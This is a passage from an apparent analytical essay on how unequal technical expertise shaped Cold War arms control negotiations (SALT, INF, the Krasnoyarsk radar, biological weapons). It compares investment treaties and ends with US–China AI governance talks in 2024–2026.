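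The Soviet Union kept its position only on mobile missiles. An internal Soviet analysis estimated that, under a nominal limit of 6,000 warheads each, the counting rules would let the United States deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union about 7,400. One would expect this pattern if the two governments were mainly competing, with the weaker side making most of the concessions and both sides using theory to defend positions they already held.

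The American complaint about heavy missiles had some merit, even though it served American interests. In speeches published by *Time* in 1987, Sakharov, who had no interest in an American advantage, also identified missiles in vulnerable silos as the main source of strategic instability. He wanted Moscow to cut them by more than its other weapons, despite the expense, and to replace some of them with mobile missiles, which American negotiators were then trying to ban.

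### Untying the package

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in strategic weapons and the removal of intermediate-range missiles from Europe. He made both conditional on confining SDI research to the laboratory. Soviet negotiators called this combination "the package". Reagan rejected the limit on SDI research, and the summit ended without an agreement.

The package had a serious argument in its favour. A defence that could stop 1,000 warheads would matter little against 10,000 but a great deal against 2,000, so the Soviet Union might cut its missiles and then find that SDI was effective against the rest. The SS-20 could not reach the United States, so this argument did not apply to it, which suggests that Moscow included it mainly to put pressure on Washington.

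Gorbachev had begun to doubt the importance of SDI well before he gave up the package. Savranskaya and Blanton report that he urged the Politburo in March 1986 to "stop being afraid of SDI". Shortly before Reykjavik, Chernyaev advised him not to make cuts in strategic weapons depend on missile defence at first, but to tie missile defence to a nuclear test ban. Gorbachev went to the summit with the package anyway. The Defence Ministry, represented there by Akhromeev, had accepted the terms on intermediate-range missiles only as part of the package. But according to the National Security Archive, notes from a Politburo meeting on 30 October show that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula for further SDI research.

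In the first week of February 1987, a group from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy organisation, visited Moscow. It included Kissinger, Vance and Harold Brown, all of whom Soviet officials knew from SALT. The visitors told Akhromeev that they saw no prospect of progress while the issues were tied together, but he defended the package.

Sakharov spoke a week later, at an international forum in Moscow from 14 to 16 February. The authorities had released him from exile only in December. He argued that if Moscow insisted on the package, the arms race would go on and the United States would certainly deploy SDI. If Moscow dropped the package, the two countries could start cutting their missiles, and he expected SDI to lose support in Congress. If the Americans deployed SDI anyway, the Soviet Union could stop its cuts, build mobile missiles and develop weapons to destroy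 the satellites. This would cost about as much as continuing the arms race, so Moscow would be little worse off than if it had kept the package.

The argument assumes that the Soviet Union could rebuild its forces as fast as the Americans put up satellites. This was plausible, since even the early system that Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, was proposing would have taken several years to deploy. *Pravda* reported Sakharov's criticism of SDI but left out the proposal he considered most important.

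Velikhov and Kokoshin replied to Sakharov at the forum. He wrote that they argued at length against "some of my ideas", but he did not say which ones. They probably defended the package, because it was still official policy and Sakharov had centred his remarks on it.

On 25 February, Alexander Yakovlev sent Gorbachev a long memorandum urging him to untie the package. Yakovlev had once directed IMEMO, and Gorbachev had since promoted him to a senior party post. According to the National Security Archive's (2019) summary, he wrote mainly about American politics and said little about SDI or Soviet security. He argued that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, that the right wing of Reagan's party was strong, and that Moscow had less than two years to get an agreement from him. Only a major initiative would persuade the administration to negotiate seriously.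 Yakovlev also warned that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, which would damage its reputation in Europe unless it had something better to announce.

The Politburo approved the change the next day. Andrei Gromyko, by then the head of state, formally proposed it, although Gorbachev and his closest colleagues had probably decided on it before the meeting. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze made arguments very close to Yakovlev's. Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February.

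An older posting by the National Security Archive (2005) dates the memorandum to about December 1986. That cannot be right, because Yakovlev was analysing the American visit of the following February. The date matters because if Gorbachev had read the memorandum in December, before Sakharov's speech, the speech could have added little to what he already knew from it.

### How well the explanations fit

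Sakharov called for the change in public less than two weeks before it happened, and the American journalist Frances FitzGerald credited him with "breaking the spell" of the package. Savranskaya and Blanton doubt this, because Gorbachev's internal documents point to other people. Sakharov also wanted to cut long-range missiles without waiting for a deal on SDI, which Moscow refused to do until September 1989. The 1991 Soviet declaration on the ABM Treaty resembles his advice to stop the cuts if the Americans deployed a missile defence, but Nazarkin had reached a similar position separately.

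The case that Velikhov and Sagdeev changed policy is stronger. Savranskaya and Blanton give them part of the credit for reducing Gorbachev's fear of SDI. If the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based defence cheaply, it had little reason to give up a useful treaty to prevent one. Sakharov drew this conclusion, relying on much the same countermeasures as the Committee of Soviet Scientists. Velikhov may have told Gorbachev the same in private while defending official policy in public, but no document shows that he did.

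Savranskaya and Blanton probably overstate how far the fear of SDI had faded. In September 1987 Gorbachev was still writing to Reagan about the danger of "strategic offensive weapons in space", and in October he was asking for a ten-year promise to stay in the ABM Treaty before he would sign a treaty on strategic weapons. He had evidently decided that SDI should not block an agreement on intermediate-range missiles, a smaller change of mind than deciding that SDI was harmless. The physicists could have helped him reach that conclusion without persuading him of their whole case.

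Adler's explanation helps least with this decision. The known discussion was about Reagan's remaining time in office and European opinion, and hardly touched on first strikes or stability. According to Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Gorbachev did not want to learn more than he needed to about strategic stability or the Soviet arsenal. One minister recalled that Gorbachev showed little interest in missile technology at a 1987 meeting on SDI. This suggests that a leader could make a major arms control decision without absorbing much of the theory, though it does not refute Adler, whose own case was the ABM Treaty.

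Checkel's explanation fits better. Yakovlev came from an institute, he had recently moved close to the leadership, and the deadlock after Reykjavik gave him an opening. He knew American politics, the subject IMEMO and the USA Institute had always been best at. However, the American government had already been asking for a separate treaty, and Kissinger's group had just repeated the request in Moscow, so this was not an institute's idea that had lacked only a political opening. Yakovlev contributed a reason to accept the request and an argument for doing so at once.

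The timing also fits Stein's account, since Gorbachev tried the package at Reykjavik, saw it fail, and dropped it four months later.

The speed of the decision supports Evangelista, and what followed supports him more strongly. In April George Shultz, the American secretary of state, asked Gorbachev to include a new Soviet missile, the Oka, in the treaty, although Soviet tests had shown a range of only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. Gorbachev agreed on the 14th. According to Akhromeev and Kornienko, he and Shevardnadze deliberately kept Akhromeev out of that part of the meeting. The military had to destroy 239 of the missiles, and the leadership threatened officers who objected with party discipline. Sokolov, the defence minister, called the concession a "state crime". At the end of May Gorbachev used the light aircraft's landing near Red Square as an opportunity to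 replace him. In Evangelista's account, this kind of power helped scientists who had the leader's support. Here it allowed Gorbachev to exclude the officers who knew most about the missile.

The February meeting also seems to pass Brooks and Wohlforth's test, but the support voiced there is weak evidence of what the speakers believed. Gromyko proposed the change, and both Sokolov and Yegor Ligachev, a conservative party secretary, spoke for it, but nobody at first wanted to oppose the general secretary openly. Sokolov later attacked the treaty, and Akhromeev had defended the package only three weeks before the meeting. Economic decline developed over years, so it cannot explain why Gorbachev kept the package in October and dropped it in February. It better explains why he wanted an agreement badly enough to make concessions.

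The concessions fit the competitive account. Moscow accepted the American demand for a separate treaty and then gave up the Oka. It also had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. But the treaty removed the Pershing II, which gave the Soviet military its own reason to support it. Gorbachev also offered inspections that went further than the Americans were prepared to accept, which a government only giving way to pressure would not have needed to do.

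The most likely explanation combines several of these. The economy gave Gorbachev a strong reason to want an agreement, and American refusals showed him that the package would not produce one. The physicists probably made dropping the package seem less risky, and Yakovlev then gave him a reason to act that month. The evidence is strongest for Yakovlev's part, since his memorandum came a day before the decision and Gorbachev repeated its arguments. It is much weaker for the physicists, though they have received more attention.

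### Why influence is hard to trace

One reason for that attention is that the scientists left detailed accounts of their work. Evangelista had some party archive documents on the early Pugwash meetings, but for the 1980s he repeatedly cites a July 1992 interview with Velikhov and memoirs by Sagdeev and Georgy Arbatov. Such witnesses are often the only people who know what happened. But they tend to remember the occasions when a leader listened, and scientists who were ignored have less reason to write memoirs.

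Politicians' memoirs are no more reliable. Shevardnadze later answered his critics by writing that Akhromeev had sat beside Gorbachev during the talks about the Oka and must have agreed. The Soviet transcripts show that Akhromeev arrived after that discussion had ended. Historians could correct Shevardnadze because the transcripts had become available, but no comparable record exists for most conversations between a scientist and a Soviet leader.

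Even well-documented advice may not have changed anyone's mind, because leaders often choose advisers who already agree with them. The historian David Holloway notes that Gorbachev himself arranged for Yakovlev to return from his post as an ambassador to head IMEMO. Holloway judges that the advisers helped to define the direction of policy but did not determine it. Yakovlev's memorandum contradicted the position Gorbachev had taken at Reykjavik, which makes it better evidence of influence than advice that repeated what he already thought. But Gorbachev had been softening that position since October, and Yakovlev knew him well enough to judge what he was ready to hear. Sakharov was the only person in this story whom Gorbachev had not chosen as an adviser, and no known document shows that his speech had any effect.

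New ideas and economic trouble also reached the leadership at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate without cases in which only one was present. The USA Institute provides something close to such a case. In memoranda written around 1970, when the economy was in less trouble, it warned of the cost of the arms race. Soviet leaders signed the SALT agreements but went on building missiles, so the argument alone was evidently not enough to stop the build-up.

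Evangelista planned a broader comparison of Soviet policy since the 1950s for the research behind his later book, *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He compared issues on which foreign and Soviet experts worked together with issues on which they did not, and periods when the leadership was open to change with periods when it was closed. He also included cases in which Soviet policy did not become more moderate. This is much better than studying only successes. But scientists may have chosen to work on the issues where they thought they could win, in which case the comparison would overstate their influence.

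The official records can mislead too. On 16 April 1987, two days after he agreed to include the Oka, Gorbachev told the Politburo that his conversation with Shultz had been "good but empty". The record of that meeting does not mention the concession. He presented it to the Politburo as a new decision on 9 July, after NATO had adopted a matching position. A historian with only the Politburo records would date the decision almost three months too late, and might look for its cause in advice that Gorbachev received after he had made up his mind.

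## What unequal expertise does to an agreement

Soviet diplomats helped conclude the SALT agreements while knowing little about their own country's missiles, and Gorbachev accepted the INF Treaty without much interest in strategic theory. Two governments can evidently reach an agreement without equal expertise. But the side that understands less may sign something it regrets, or fail to recognize a good offer and turn it down.

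### Four meanings of "comparable expertise"

Equal numbers of specialists are not enough to make two sides' expertise comparable. The two SALT delegations were about the same size, but that did not help a Soviet diplomat whose military colleagues would not talk to him.

It could also mean shared concepts, so that both sides use terms such as "stability" or "heavy missile" in the same way and broadly agree on why a weapon is dangerous.

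A third possibility is equal access to data. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the first round, told WGBH that the Soviet Union could check American forces much more easily than the United States could check Soviet ones. It could read about American forces in budget hearings and trade magazines, while Soviet publications contained nothing that Moscow wanted to hide. The Soviet state therefore had better access, even though its diplomats knew less about Soviet weapons than the Americans did.

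Finally, it could mean the ability to check an offer. Before signing, someone the leaders trust has to work out how the terms would affect both sides' forces, and afterward someone has to be able to tell whether the other side is complying.

An agreement most needs governments to be able to judge each other's proposals. A government with six good analysts who have seen the right figures can judge a proposal that sixty people wrote. The agreement also needs some data and shared definitions, but only enough to make this checking possible.

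### A fair deal or a trap

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a government receives an offer that is either fair or a trap. A fair deal is worth +10 to it, a trap is worth −40, and refusing is worth 0. If it thinks the offer is 60 per cent likely to be fair, signing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40, or −10 on average, so it refuses. It would have to be more than 80 per cent sure the offer was fair before signing made sense.

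If this government has advisers who judge both fair offers and traps correctly 80 per cent of the time, there is a 48 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.8) that the offer is fair and they approve it, and an 8 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.2) that it is a trap and they approve it. They therefore approve 56 per cent of the time, and an offer they approve has about an 86 per cent chance (48/56) of being fair. Signing it is then worth about +2.9, so the government accepts.

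A more trusting government, one that starts out 90 per cent sure the deal is fair, signs without any advice and expects +5. With the same advisers, it signs 74 per cent of the time and expects +6.4. It wrongly turns down a fair deal 18 per cent of the time, which lowers its expected gain by 1.8, but it avoids a trap 8 per cent of the time, which raises it by 3.2.

The table also includes a very suspicious government and a very trusting one. Each value is an average over every report the advisers might make, so the figure for 60 per cent is lower than the +2.9 that follows a favourable report.

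| Initial belief that the offer is fair | Without advice | Value | With advice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Refuses | 0 | Refuses | 0 |
| 60% | Refuses | 0 | Signs 56% of the time | +1.6 |
| 90% | Signs | +5 | Signs 74% of the time | +6.4 |
| 97% | Signs | +8.5 | Signs | +8.5 |

Expertise can therefore produce more agreements or fewer, better ones, depending on how suspicious the government was at first. With these numbers, the advisers make a difference only if the government starts out between about 50 and 94 per cent sure. If it starts at 40 per cent, even a favourable report raises its confidence to only 73 per cent, which is not enough.

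The second row also shows why a negotiator with an honest offer might want the other side to have better advisers, since without them the other side refuses. This is one possible reason American physicists spent years explaining missile defence to Soviet colleagues.

The illustration leaves out that refusing an agreement usually has drawbacks in an arms race, and that a rival who expects its traps to be spotted has less reason to set them. It also assumes that the advisers are honest. An officer who calls every proposed limit a trap gives his government no information, however much he knows about missiles.

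### "There must be some angle"

Dobrynin received an offer like this in March 1972. Kissinger suggested that the Soviet Union could have missile submarines numbering in the mid-50s, against 41 American ones, if it scrapped old land-based missiles. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), a formerly classified history by State Department historians, quotes Kissinger's note that Dobrynin could not understand why the Americans wanted such an unequal agreement. Dobrynin asked, "There must be some angle. What is it?" and Kissinger said there was none.

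Dobrynin was right to be suspicious. In February he had suggested that a freeze would stop the Soviet submarine programme while the Americans prepared to start building a new submarine, the Trident, when it ended. The US Navy had no plans to add missile submarines during the five years of the freeze, so the limit barely restricted it.

Brezhnev raised the same point with Nixon in Moscow that May. According to Helmut Sonnenfeldt's notes, Brezhnev relied on a *Washington Post* report that the United States was planning ten large new submarines. Nixon and Kissinger answered that none would enter service before 1979, and that any that appeared during the freeze would have to replace older boats. Brezhnev also admitted he was not sure the Soviet Union could afford to build up to its limit of 950 submarine missiles in its current five-year plan.

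Each side could go on doing most of what it had planned, so the offer was neither a concession nor much of a trap. Dobrynin didn't know much about missiles, but he knew enough to ask the right question, and he worked out the American motive partly from data in a newspaper.

### The missing definition of "heavy"

The Soviet negotiators understood the most disputed term in the Interim Agreement better than the Americans did. Article II, reprinted in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, barred both countries from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Americans wanted this rule to stop the Soviet Union from replacing its many smaller missiles with more weapons like the SS-9, but the agreement did not define "heavy".

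The American delegation had repeatedly asked for a definition of a heavy ICBM, and the Soviet delegation had refused. The Americans therefore issued a unilateral statement, which appears in the notes to Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*. In it they regretted the Soviet refusal and declared that the United States would treat any ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11. The statement did not bind the Soviet side, which had not agreed to it.

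Moscow was then developing the SS-19, which was considerably larger than the SS-11 and later carried six warheads. Under the American definition it would have been a heavy missile, and the Soviet Union could not have put it in SS-11 silos. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that such ambiguities came from Soviet strategic interests, not from a lack of understanding. The paper was hostile to SALT, but in this case it was probably right. The Soviet diplomats may not have known about the SS-19, but the people who wrote their instructions surely did.

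The Americans also knew that the two sides had not agreed on a definition of heavy missiles. In a message to Smith on 19 May, a few days before the summit, Kissinger (1972) listed the definition among the issues still open. The Americans signed anyway because they wanted the freeze on launchers and the summit was about to start. More expertise on either side would probably not have produced a definition. If the Americans had insisted on one, the Soviet Union might have refused the whole agreement.

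The gap later mattered a great deal to some American officials. The Defense Department's *SALT II*, a history of the second round, describes how James Schlesinger and his staff feared that the SS-19 and the even bigger SS-18 would be able to destroy the American Minuteman missiles in their silos. But in 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought such an attack would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, and the Air Force, which operated the Minuteman, considered the danger greatly exaggerated. The American government had plenty of experts, but they disagreed about whether the missing definition had made the country less safe.

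SALT II finally defined a heavy missile in 1979, as one bigger than the heaviest light missile that either side had deployed. By then this was the SS-19, which the Americans had tried to keep out of the light category.

### Kissinger without his specialists

At the Moscow summit in May 1972, it was the Americans who lacked technical advice, because Smith and his delegation were still in Helsinki. Nixon did not want Smith to get the credit for the agreements, and Kissinger later admitted that his own vanity had also helped keep the delegation away. Smith's relations with the White House were already poor. He told WGBH that the delegation often received its instructions very late because Nixon disliked having errors pointed out. In the U.S. State Department's documents on SALT, the editor describes some exchanges between Smith and Kissinger as a dialogue of miscommunication.

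The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* for 25 May lists Kissinger with three members of the National Security Council staff. None of the three came from the delegation that had spent two and a half years on the details. The Soviet participants were Gromyko, Dobrynin, Kornienko and Leonid Smirnov, who headed the Military-Industrial Commission and so oversaw the production of the weapons they were discussing.

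The most dangerous mistake came two days earlier, when Nixon and Kissinger proposed that neither side should increase the size of its land-based missiles by more than 15 per cent. When the news reached Helsinki, Smith's military adviser saw at once that this would stop the United States from replacing older Minuteman missiles with the larger Minuteman III, which carried multiple warheads. Smith sent word that the 15 per cent had to be measured from the SS-11, the largest light missile on either side, which left plenty of room for the Minuteman III. Some Americans would have welcomed a limit on multiple warheads, but the president had nearly proposed one by accident.

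Brezhnev was no better prepared. He accepted an American demand that each country's two missile defence sites be 1,500 kilometres apart, unaware that the delegations had already settled on 1,300. He also seemed to accept limits on missile size that his own negotiators had resisted. He told Nixon that the experts in Helsinki knew the details better than he did. Both leaders needed correcting, but Brezhnev's colleagues could do it in person. After a Politburo meeting, Gromyko withdrew the concessions in the early hours of 24 May.

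The two sides then argued over how far a country could enlarge its silos. Gromyko offered to add "substantially" to a sentence that had banned any increase, and called this a concession. Kissinger wanted a figure of 10 to 15 per cent. Smirnov objected to being so specific and asked what they would do about 15½ per cent.

The Soviet side accepted the figure the next day, but Kissinger had not realised what it meant. Widening a round silo by 15 per cent increases its volume by 32 per cent, because 1.15 × 1.15 is about 1.32. Deepening it by 15 per cent as well increases the volume by 52 per cent. The SALT II text, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, avoids the problem by limiting the increase in volume to 32 per cent.

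They also had to agree on how many submarine missiles the Soviet Union could have before it had to start scrapping old ones. Smirnov said it had 48 modern submarines with 16 missiles each, or 768 missiles. Kissinger did not believe there were 48, since American intelligence had counted 41 to 43, including those under construction. They settled on 740, a number the Americans had devised. Smith explained in his message that the figure was fairly arbitrary and towards the top of the intelligence estimate of 708 to 752. It was convenient because 740 plus the 209 oldest Soviet land-based missiles came to almost exactly the ceiling of 950.

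In this negotiation about Soviet forces, the Americans supplied the number and the Soviet side did not have to prove anything. Critics in Congress later complained that the high figure gave the Soviet Union a free ride. Smirnov's knowledge gave him an advantage, but he did not win every point. When he asked what the Americans meant by "H-class" submarines, a Western name, Kissinger explained that these were the older nuclear-powered boats. Smirnov replied that he had always meant to count them, a concession that neither Kissinger nor the negotiators in Helsinki had noticed.

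The delegations finished the texts on their way to Moscow, and on the evening of 26 May Nixon and Brezhnev signed documents that contained errors. They signed corrected copies the next day. That July, Kissinger and Dobrynin signed a clarification about old diesel submarines, and no one told the American delegation. An oversight in the clarification would have allowed the Soviet Union to put an entirely new type of missile on those boats without counting it. The Soviet Union never did so, but when the document became public in 1974, it gave opponents of arms control something to attack.

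The State Department historians conclude that the summit did not fundamentally change the agreements. Most of the terms were already settled, and Kissinger could still reach his experts by cable. The case shows the risk of holding technical talks without technical advice, and how much years of preparation can reduce that risk.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, but this radar was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

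The Krasnoyarsk radar was in fact an early-warning radar. The Soviet military wanted to close a gap in its coverage through which American submarines in the North Pacific could have fired missiles. To obey the treaty, it would have had to build near the northern or eastern coast, on frozen ground far from railways and power stations, and it might have needed two radars to cover the same area. Building at Krasnoyarsk was cheaper and easier. The officials who approved the site appear to have known that it broke the rule.

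In September 1987 the Soviet government allowed three members of the US House of Representatives and their advisers to visit the radar. They found an unfinished building with no special protection against attack, and judged that the radar was poorly suited to guiding interceptors. This was reassuring about its military purpose but did not settle the legal question. The breach was the radar's location and the direction it faced, which satellites had already shown.

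Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament in October 1989, and the Soviet Union dismantled the station. He said the leadership had taken four years to learn the whole truth. That may have been partly an excuse, but it fits what Dobrynin and others said about how little the military told the Foreign Ministry.

Better-trained Soviet negotiators could not have prevented this violation, because the military understood the rule and chose to break it. A foreign minister with access to the plans might have objected in time. The Americans were able to check compliance and found the radar years before it could have operated, as the treaty's drafters had intended. They could not make Moscow stop building it in 1983, but they had time to decide how to respond.

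### Biological weapons

In April 1972, a month before the summit, the two governments signed another agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody could check in this way. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It allowed work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as vaccines, without stating what quantities were acceptable, and it provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

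Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, helped to persuade the Soviet leadership that genetic engineering could produce better biological weapons. In the early 1970s the government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian pharmaceutical work but secretly developed weapons. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Many of them had the expertise to do genuine vaccine research in the same buildings, which made the deception more convincing.

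American biologists were at least as good, but this helped very little. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to present their evidence. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up American biological weapons, found their explanation plausible. In 1992 he was able to lead a team to Sverdlovsk. The team found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of a military laboratory on one particular day, which pointed to a leak.

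Meselson knew about as much about anthrax in 1988 as in 1992, but in 1992 he also had the addresses of the dead, the wind records and people to interview. Advisers who cannot see the evidence may be right only half the time, however skilled they are, and in the earlier illustration such advice leaves a government as uncertain as it was before. Western governments learned far more about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989, than from outside scientists.

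The Soviet experts understood the treaty well, and some of them used that knowledge to evade it. This is the strongest case against the idea that an agreement is sound when both sides have expertise.

### Investment treaties

In the arms talks, the less expert side was usually suspicious. Bilateral investment treaties show what can happen when the less expert side is trusting. These treaties protect companies from one country that invest in the other, and most allow a company to take the host government to international arbitration. According to the UN's trade and development body, the number of these treaties worldwide rose from 385 at the end of 1989 to 1,857 at the end of 1999. Many developing countries signed them in the hope of attracting investment, often working from a text that the richer country had drafted.

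In *When the Claim Hits* (2013), Lauge Poulsen and Emma Aisbett examined whether these governments had understood the risk. They interviewed officials and analysed statistically how a country's treaty signing changed after an investor brought a claim against it. Governments that had studied the treaties carefully should have become more cautious when investors began to win cases against other countries. Poulsen and Aisbett found that developing countries often ignored the risk and slowed their signing of treaties only after they faced a claim themselves.

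This was an expensive way to learn. In 2003 the Czech Republic, which had signed many investment treaties after communist rule ended, had to pay about $350 million to a foreign investor in a television station.

The pattern could have other causes. Countries eventually run out of partners to sign with, and a government in an economic crisis may face claims and lose interest in new treaties at the same time. Some governments may also have thought the investment was worth the risk. But these explanations do not easily explain why governments learned so much less from a claim against a neighbour than from one against themselves.

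In the illustration, a government with such trust thinks offers are 90 per cent likely to be fair, so it signs them all, expecting an average of +5. If only 60 per cent are fair, it gets an average of −10. With advisers who are right 80 per cent of the time, it would sign only the offers they approved and average +1.6, even if it still believed that 90 per cent of offers were fair.

The comparison with SALT has limits. Developing countries dealt with many separate partners and usually lacked lawyers who specialised in the subject. The Soviet Union had plenty of experts, but they did not share enough information with its diplomats. It also treated any American proposal as a possible trap, which protected it from the kind of mistake the Czech government made but probably made it lose time and miss some good offers.

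### Agreement on words

Teaching both sides the same vocabulary is a common remedy for unequal expertise, but it can hide a disagreement. Smith recalled that the Soviet negotiators surprised the Americans at the first session by saying bluntly that missile defences were dangerous. They said they had once thought such weapons humane because they protected people, but now saw that they could be destabilising. When Moscow signed the ABM Treaty, many Americans concluded that it had accepted mutual vulnerability, the idea that both countries are safer if neither can protect itself from retaliation. Hines's interviews suggest that the Soviet military, at least, had not accepted this idea.

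American specialists argued for years about how to interpret Soviet military writing. *The Decline of Arms Control* (Pietrzyk, 1986), an undergraduate thesis that surveys the debate, describes two groups. One, including Richard Pipes and Harriet Fast Scott, read this writing as a plan to win a nuclear war. The other, including Holloway and Garthoff, replied that it was a poor guide to what the political leaders thought, and that those leaders generally accepted mutual deterrence. Both groups were partly right, because the generals and the politicians did not think alike.

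Pietrzyk also suggests that misunderstanding may have helped détente by hiding how far apart the two governments were. If Nixon had known that Soviet missiles would keep becoming more threatening, and Brezhnev had known that Americans would demand better treatment of Soviet Jews, they might never have pursued it. Misunderstanding may also have helped them agree on the "Basic Principles" they signed in Moscow in 1972, which endorsed "peaceful coexistence". In Soviet usage, this term allowed the struggle against capitalism to continue in other countries. Many Americans expected it to mean restraint, and felt cheated when Soviet forces or allies appeared in Angola and Afghanistan.

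A false agreement did less harm where the treaty had precise terms. A limit of 100 interceptors applied whether or not the Soviet General Staff believed in mutual vulnerability. The false agreement did more harm by creating wrong expectations about matters the treaties did not cover. Americans who thought that Moscow shared their theory expected it to stop building once it could retaliate, and many of them saw the SS-19 and the SS-20 as a betrayal, though neither missile broke the agreements of 1972.

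Negotiators can check for this problem before they sign by asking the other side to apply a term to a particular weapon. The Americans tried this with the word "heavy" and learned something useful from the Soviet refusal to answer. They had no similar test for "stability", which both sides could agree on without deciding anything about a missile.

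## Unequal expertise in talks on AI

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, made the best-known case that experts could help limit military AI, as physicists and strategists helped limit missile defence. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), he used Adler's account of how American ideas about arms control reached Moscow. He argued that an organised community of experts can start the process of arms control, and that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them.

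Maas was more pessimistic about safety. He expected many military uses of AI to suffer "normal accidents", the sociologists' term for failures that arise when the parts of a complex, fast system interact in ways nobody foresaw. A person supervising such a system may not be able to stop the failure in time, so he thought assurances of "meaningful human control" were largely inadequate.

The argument about experts has the same weakness as Adler's. American physicists probably gave senior Soviet scientists a good case against missile defence, but the evidence that this influenced the Politburo is much weaker. The Americans of the 1960s also had a fairly complete theory to pass on, while AI researchers agree much less about which systems are dangerous and which limits would help.

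Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), explained success differently. They argued that states limit a weapon when they want to and can make the limit work. Whether they want a limit depends on the weapon's military value compared with its "horribleness", which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and the danger of upsetting the political order. Most states have given up chemical weapons, which armies seldom found decisive, while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. Experts can help make a limit workable, for instance by defining exactly what it covers, but they have less influence over how much a government values the weapon.

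By 2026 some supporters of expert contact had dropped the aim of arms control. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want specialists from the US and Chinese governments to meet regularly and compare ways of testing and controlling AI models. Under their proposal, neither government would make its own safety measures depend on what the other did.

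### The official talks

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a "mismatch" because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. They think this is why the discussion turned to politics and trade.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) names Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department as leaders of the American side. Both were responsible for technology policy, but neither attended as a working scientist. The Chinese delegation included representatives of the science and industry ministries and of the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services.

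The Chinese chairman, Yang Tao, ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*. He was a diplomat responsible for a region, while the two US officials he faced were responsible for a technology. That difference is real, but we cannot tell from a list of ministries whether the technical people spoke or what they were free to share. The Soviet delegation at SALT included a general with access to the war plans, and its diplomats still learned about Soviet missiles from the Americans.

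The two governments also wanted different things. An American official told Radio Free Asia (*US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*) that Washington wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and expected no major deals. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China hoped to gain insight and influence and to look like a responsible power. In Geneva the Chinese representatives objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, a trade dispute that might have arisen even between equally expert delegations.

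China-US Focus (2024) reported that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, each government had its own reasons for this policy, and the two governments negotiated only over when and how to announce it.

The talks resumed in 2026 under President Trump. The table draws on Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) for May, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) for September, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) for November.

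| Date | Place | Who led | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Chhabra and Center; Yang Tao | An exchange of views |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to hold talks between the governments |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Scott Bessent, treasury secretary; He Lifeng, vice-premier | Discussion of AI during trade talks |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
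| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Agreement, according to Bessent, that humans should be involved in military decisions |

China's commerce ministry said that the New York discussion took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent and He already met there regularly, which made it a convenient place to start, but neither man is a specialist in AI. In October a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

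In July MacCarthy and Schonander passed on a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee. Like the members of the Big Five, he could speak for the leadership, but he would still need specialists to tell him whether an American proposal made sense.

### Undefined words

The US and Chinese governments use different names for the subject of their talks. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference may only be a matter of taste, but it could matter if one government thinks the incident channel covers only the most advanced systems.

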